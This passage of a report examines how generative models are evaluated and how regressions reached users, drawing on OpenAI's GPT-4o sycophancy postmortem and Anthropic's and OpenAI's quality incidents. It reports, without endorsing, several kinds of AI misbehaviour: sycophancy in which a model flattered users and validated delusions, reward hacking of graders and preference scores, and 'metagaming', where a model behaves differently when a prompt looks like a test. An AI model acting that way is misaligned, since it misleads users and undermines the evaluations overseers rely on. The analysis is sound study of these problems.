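The gap grew from about 2 points to 17.7, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. By comparison, papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points as progress. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table is usually seen from above with chairs or people around it. It failed to find a table in a good picture from a newer model.

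The drift also changed the ranking. People scored Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel, but GenEval scored it 3.4 points lower. A team that relied on GenEval could have rejected its better model. The test had also become too easy, since people gave four of the eight generators at least 94.8 percent when the prompts were more detailed.

*EPIC* (2026) found a similar problem with its own images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 190 of the 227 images that GenEval had failed to be correct. Like Google's manual review of flagged outputs, this check could not find incorrect images that had passed, and it used no human raters.

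The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each containing 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. In the human ratings, the best generator got 85.3 percent of atoms right but 35.8 percent of whole prompts. These figures are roughly consistent, since a model that had an 85.3 percent chance of getting each atom right, independently of the others, would get about 38 percent of the prompts entirely right.

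For automatic scoring, a vision model answers one question about each atom, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, so one clear mistake lowers the score more. Kamath and colleagues found that a correct image would score higher than an incorrect one 94.5 percent of the time with this method, and 92.4 percent of the time with a single question about the whole prompt.

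Metrics that use a vision model as the judge can still drift from human ratings. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen vision models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With a single question per image, each model's ratings matched human ratings well for image generators older than the model, and less and less well for newer ones. Asking about each atom separately reduced the decline, but they warn that this method could drift too. A team training a new generator is always testing one newer than its judge, so it needs people to recheck the judge from time to time.

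Current vision models still agree with people less than people agree with one another. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini judge agreed with the human majority on 86 percent of 1,200 checks of specific requirements, while individual people averaged 94.8 percent. The judge was slightly too strict, with 95 wrong rejections and 73 wrong acceptances. It still ranked the same three generators highest, in the same order, as a second automated judge did.

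Scores during training are noisier than those in published tables. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes generating one image per prompt for each checkpoint during training and four per prompt afterwards. With one image per prompt, the noise on GenEval 2 was about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. The difference between two checkpoints of the second generator would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is larger than many of the gains developers hope to find. Generating four images per prompt would halve that error.

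### Preference scores and human arenas

An image can include everything in the prompt and still be ugly. Learned preference scores are meant to measure overall appeal. They come from a network trained on people's choices between images, much like the reward models used for text. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* notes that one of these scores, ImageReward, matched human rankings better than FID or the CLIP score. A learned preference score takes little compute per image and works on single images, so a team can compute it for every checkpoint. It is also an obvious training target, and a generator trained on it could learn to exploit its mistakes, as language models do with reward models. Since its training data came from older generators, it may drift as GenEval did.

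People therefore still make the main comparisons of finished image models, either in public arenas that work like Chatbot Arena or in studies that developers commission. Podell and colleagues collected 17,153 comparisons between SDXL and Midjourney 5.1, and people chose SDXL 54.9 percent of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be only 0.4 points. But the researchers used just five prompts from each category of a standard set, so the result is less certain than that.

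Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes an evaluation that used both human ratings and automatic metrics. People rated the images for overall preference, visual appeal and match with the prompt, while the automatic metrics covered image quality and match with the prompt. Google published Elo ratings and win rates based on people's overall preferences on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts. It did not name the automatic metrics or give their results, which suggests that it considered the human comparisons more convincing evidence of quality.

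Like the Gemini cards of that time, the Imagen 4 card divides safety testing into development evaluations and assurance evaluations. The development evaluations covered violations of policies on violence, hate and sexual content. Google reports, without figures, that Imagen 4 "performed similar to or better than Imagen 3" on them. Specialised teams outside the development team designed and ran the assurance evaluations, which covered content safety, including child safety, and how the model represents people. The card gives no results for these. Google used red teaming throughout development to decide what both kinds of evaluation should cover.

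### Video

Video adds motion, which scores for individual frames cannot measure. Shuffling a clip's frames would ruin the video but leave the average score per frame unchanged. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) addresses this by applying the FID formula to features of whole clips, extracted by I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions.

The choice of network also matters for video. A network trained to label actions can often recognise swimming from the pool alone, so it may learn little about whether the swimmer moves naturally. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* cites a 2024 proposal to replace I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which learned from videos without action labels. This made the distance more sensitive to motion, but the formula stayed the same, so a team still gets one number that mixes the realism of clips with their variety. People watching a clip can notice that a cup has vanished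 behind a hand or that a walker's feet slide, and the team can use their comments to decide what to fix.

### Speech

Developers of speech generators usually rely on the mean opinion score. Listeners rate each recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), often for how natural it sounds, and the score is the average rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a team needs about 1,600 independent ratings per version to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 between two versions.

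The score also depends on what else the listeners hear, because they tend to use most of the scale even when the recordings differ only a little. The same recordings from a checkpoint might get 4.2 in a session with an old, robotic system and 3.6 in a session with several nearly human ones. As with raters whose standards drift, the remedy is to test the old and new checkpoints in the same session, ideally with some recordings of real speakers.

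Listening takes time, so researchers have trained networks on past listening tests to predict a recording's mean opinion score. These networks generally rank systems well when the systems resemble those in the tests. They are less reliable for new kinds of generator and unfamiliar languages, much as GenEval's detector was for newer images. Their training scores also come from different sessions, and a 4 did not always represent the same quality in each. A team can check a predictor by having people rate a few dozen recordings from the current checkpoint and an older one, then seeing whether the predictor ranks them in the same order.

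Generated speech can sound natural but skip a word. Developers can check for such errors automatically by running speech recognition on the output and comparing the transcript with the intended text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended text. For example, two wrong words and one missing word in a text of 60 words give a rate of 5 percent. Some of the errors counted may come from the speech recogniser rather than the generated speech.

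## Reports of regressions that reached users

Some regressions reach users despite testing before release, and a few companies have published postmortems, detailed accounts of what went wrong. A postmortem, unlike an experiment, can show how a company weighed automated scores against people's judgement when deciding on a release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that were then part of the company's release process.

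Offline evaluations scored the model's maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model at length to judge whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and harm that malicious users might cause. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns with those of users who kept the old one.

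The offline scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed the good results, and it released the update.

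The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The weekend of general use exposed a problem that the A/B test had missed, probably more because people could post whole conversations for others to read than because of the number of users. The A/B test had mostly counted clicks and visits.

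OpenAI is less certain about what went wrong in training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always increase whichever is easiest to increase. On that reading, the update is a case of reward over-optimisation, with users' clicks as the proxy.

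### Users' clicks against experts' judgement

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The criticism is fair, but it groups the A/B test with the automated scores, even though an A/B test records what people do. OpenAI had two human signals that conflicted, the users' thumbs-up clicks and the designers' unease.

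Users and designers disagreed because users rated whether they liked one reply in their own conversation, while designers judged whether the model should behave that way at all. Someone told that their bad business plan is brilliant may like the answer, and will not learn until much later that it was wrong. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, as is always the case with thumbs-up data. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, though Schulman describes the question as understudied.

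A/B tests also measure averages, which can rise even when an update makes the model much worse for a few users. Suppose an update raises approval by 1 point among 99 percent of users and lowers it by 50 points among the other 1 percent. Average approval goes up by 0.49 points, so the update looks like an improvement.

Expert testers should not always have the final say. A feeling that something is slightly off has no measured margin of error, and a release process that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. But investigating a hunch takes little work. OpenAI could have tested this one before the release by writing a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, running both versions on them, and having people count how often each version agreed.

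The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that is more critical of OpenAI. According to the investigation, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it to protect the engagement figures.

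The two accounts differ on whether anyone named the problem. A sycophancy test would have supplied the missing information if nobody did. If a team did, managers already had the information and gave it too little weight, and they might have done the same with another test result. Neither account settles the matter, because OpenAI has an interest in the milder version and readers of The Decoder get the newspaper's version second-hand. Lambert, after talking to people who train model behaviour at several companies, writes that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That could be true of the trainers even if the product's managers were focused almost entirely on retention.

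According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI went back to had problems with sycophancy too. A test that only compares a new version with the old one will miss any fault they share.

### What OpenAI did about its promises

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

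The sycophancy test appeared within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of this improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the grader. OpenAI now also measured sycophancy in its A/B tests, which had missed it in April. The card's results from these tests are more persuasive because the prompts came from real users. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

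OpenAI also began to announce small changes. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, a notice copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The notice gave no figures, and the person who copied it complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies. The complaint and the test result may both be right, because a model can become more effusive without agreeing with more false claims.

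OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with its replacement of 3 October on two new tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on a test of emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT), and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on a test involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low starting scores are partly by design and do not represent ordinary conversations. But neither test existed when the August model came out, and people used that model for seven weeks before the improved one replaced it.

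By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing a full safety report even for an incremental update. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on mental health and on how the models performed in cases users had flagged.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result would now stop a release. The GPT-5 card reports statistically significant declines from GPT-4o in two categories of disallowed content, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the violations in the second category by hand, judged them to be minor, released the model and promised improvements. That may have been sensible, but it means that a statistically significant regression does not automatically block a release. The new process also did not prevent every decline. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Says Oops* that OpenAI's chief executive later conceded that a new version of ChatGPT was worse than the one before, saying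 "I think we just screwed that up."

### Faults in the software around the model

A company can test a checkpoint thoroughly and still give users bad answers, because the servers, settings and other software used to run the model can fail independently of it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025, none of which were in the models' parameters.

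| Fault | Began | What users got | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent short requests to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, often several in a row | 4 September |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 26 August | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | 4 to 12 September |

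The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of those requests. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

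In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide the compiler bug. The following August, engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. The bug then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

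Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation at the end of the month. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and then fixes it can still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only whether the final program works, but the user has to wait through both the mistake and the fix. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

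A benchmark can also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If a team had run a 1,000-question benchmark through the same servers as its users while 0.8 percent of requests were going to the wrong servers, about eight questions would have been affected. Even if the model had got all eight wrong, the score would have fallen by less than a point, well within the standard error of about 1.5 points. If the team had sent the benchmark only to those wrong servers, every answer would have been affected.

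Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that separate working from broken versions of its software more reliably. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. The character test would catch a repeat of the second fault almost immediately, but the continuous evaluations will catch a fault like the first only if Anthropic runs them separately on each group of servers.

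### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best documented case from 2026 also involves Anthropic. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune the complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had slightly lowered ability and greatly shortened delays for most tasks. Users complained about the change, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. It had misjudged what users wanted, but nothing in the postmortem suggests that the test results were wrong. Most users had kept the medium setting even though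 the program told them how to change it, so a team that looked only at usage data might have concluded that they were satisfied.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Ordinary benchmarks would not have triggered the bug, because their tasks seldom include an hour's pause. Unrelated experiments also hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

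The third change came on 16 April, after the Fortune article. To make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's system prompt, including 25 words between actions and 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

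Anthropic does not report the number of questions in that evaluation or a margin of error, and one drop among many evaluations may be a false alarm. A false alarm is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, and removing a few words from a prompt has little downside, so the decision was sound even on modest evidence.

Anthropic could confirm immediately that the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, was working normally. The monitoring it had promised the previous September may have helped, though the company does not say so. But monitoring the servers could not reveal a fault in the program that sends them requests. Anthropic has now promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It will also keep changes that might make the model less capable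 in limited use for a "soak period" before releasing them to everyone.

### When complaints have no single cause

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had gone through something similar in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how complaints grew around the launch of a new model in September, although neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures showed a decline. Some of the company's best engineers then spent a week working only on these complaints. They improved the reporting tool so they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and they sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

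The team investigating Codex found several small faults and no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. Codex also did worse after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to save space, and more sessions were now doing this. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also tested two months of changes to the prompts and found they had not caused a regression.

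Users' setups had meanwhile become more complex, with more external tools attached, and Tibo recommends simpler setups for the best results. Complaints about a product can therefore increase even when the product has not become worse, because people are asking more of it.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces a fault that the investigation missed to a security measure that ran each time Codex started. The measure first shipped on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI's team had tested every release going back to before that date. The developer reported the fault with a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after it shipped, and the fix is dated the next day. Users with unusual setups can find faults that a company's tests never trigger, but a report that includes the cause is far more useful than a complaint that the model feels stupid.

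### How developers release and withdraw a version

Because tests before release miss faults like these, developers usually release a new version in steps. They start with their own staff, then send it a small share of user traffic, a step often called a canary release. If the metrics for that group look normal, they raise the share to perhaps 5, 25 and then 100 percent. The old version keeps running, so withdrawing the new one mostly means sending traffic back. Changing the system prompt is even faster, but it affects the model's behaviour less than retraining.

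The stages of a rollout can be short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the next group, Business and Pro customers, began to get it one day later. In a day, a developer can notice crashes but can't learn whether users' projects are going worse.

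About a week later, on 12 September, Tibo listed faults that users had helped to find, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Instructions that users had written for earlier models were activating too often, or stopping Astra from checking its work. Some misconfigured servers had measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled. An optional experiment in managing long conversations, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 people, had made the model stop early or answer old messages.

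How fast a signal can reveal a fault depends heavily on how many replies the fault affects. Suppose users click thumbs down on 2 percent of normal replies and 6 percent of faulty ones. If δ is the resulting rise in the overall rate p, then comparing the old and new versions with the usual error rates takes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

replies in each group. A fault in 16 percent of replies raises the thumbs-down rate by 0.64 points, and about 7,500 replies per version are enough to detect it. A fault in 0.8 percent raises the rate by only 0.032 points, and detecting it takes about 3 million. With these invented click rates, Anthropic's routing fault would have been 400 times harder to detect at the start than in its worst hour. If the same unlucky users get most of the faulty replies, the team needs more data still.

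The signals differ in speed and in what they can reveal. The times in the table are rough estimates for a product with many users.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks for crashes, delays and odd characters | Broken or corrupted replies | Minutes | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Benchmarks run on the live system | Loss of the skills they test | Hours | Faults in few requests, or only in long sessions |
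| Thumbs-down clicks | Replies that annoy people | Hours to days | Bad replies that people like |
| Return rates | Changes in people's habits | A week or more | Whether people return for good reasons |
| Written complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test | Days to weeks | Faults that users cannot recognise |
| Expert testers | Changes in character or tone | Before release | Rare faults, and how common a fault is |

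Some developers also try to predict how a model will behave in use before they release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of the company's internal Codex traffic. Realistic traffic also helps because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which makes its results a weaker guide to its behaviour with users. The card has a section on such "metagaming" in evaluations.

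### Measurements by outsiders

People outside the company can track changes in a model by sending it the same prompts at different times. In the best-known attempt, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first results, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many people took these drops as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

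The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model's score depended only on how often it answered "prime". The June version had switched to answering "not prime" almost every time. In the programming test, it had started to put formatting marks around its code. These marks are useful on a web page, but they stop the text from running as a program.

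The reply is right about the programs, since the June version did better than the March one once the extra text was removed. Its explanation of the primes result is less complete. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent, which is about chance. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The model may have kept the ability but stopped using it. The effect was much the same for a company whose software depended on the old behaviour, so a test that records changes in behaviour is useful to it whatever the cause.

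Outside tests also miss faults introduced between the API and the user. In spring 2026, benchmarks run on Claude through the API would have shown no fault, because all three of Anthropic's faulty changes were in the products built on it. A test through Amazon's cloud service in August 2025 would almost never have encountered the routing fault, which affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests there. An outsider checking users' complaints has to test the same product with the same settings as those users.

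### Why the published cases are a biased sample

All of these reports concern regressions that passed the tests and that somebody noticed. Companies rarely publish regressions they catch before release. If a developer's checks stop 95 of every 100 bad updates, outsiders read only about the five that passed every check, and the checks look useless. Because outsiders cannot work out what share was caught, they cannot tell from the postmortems whether benchmarks stop more bad releases than expert testers do.

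The sample also omits faults that users did not recognise. People notice Korean words in the middle of an English sentence, but many will not notice that a model has become a little worse at medical questions. Companies that publish detailed postmortems also look worse than those that repair faults quietly, which gives developers some reason not to publish them.

Most of the explanations come from the developer alone. OpenAI's account of how several changes combined to produce sycophancy is plausible, but outsiders lack the models and data to test it. Developers could make such accounts much more informative by also reporting how many candidate releases they rejected over the same period and which check stopped each one.
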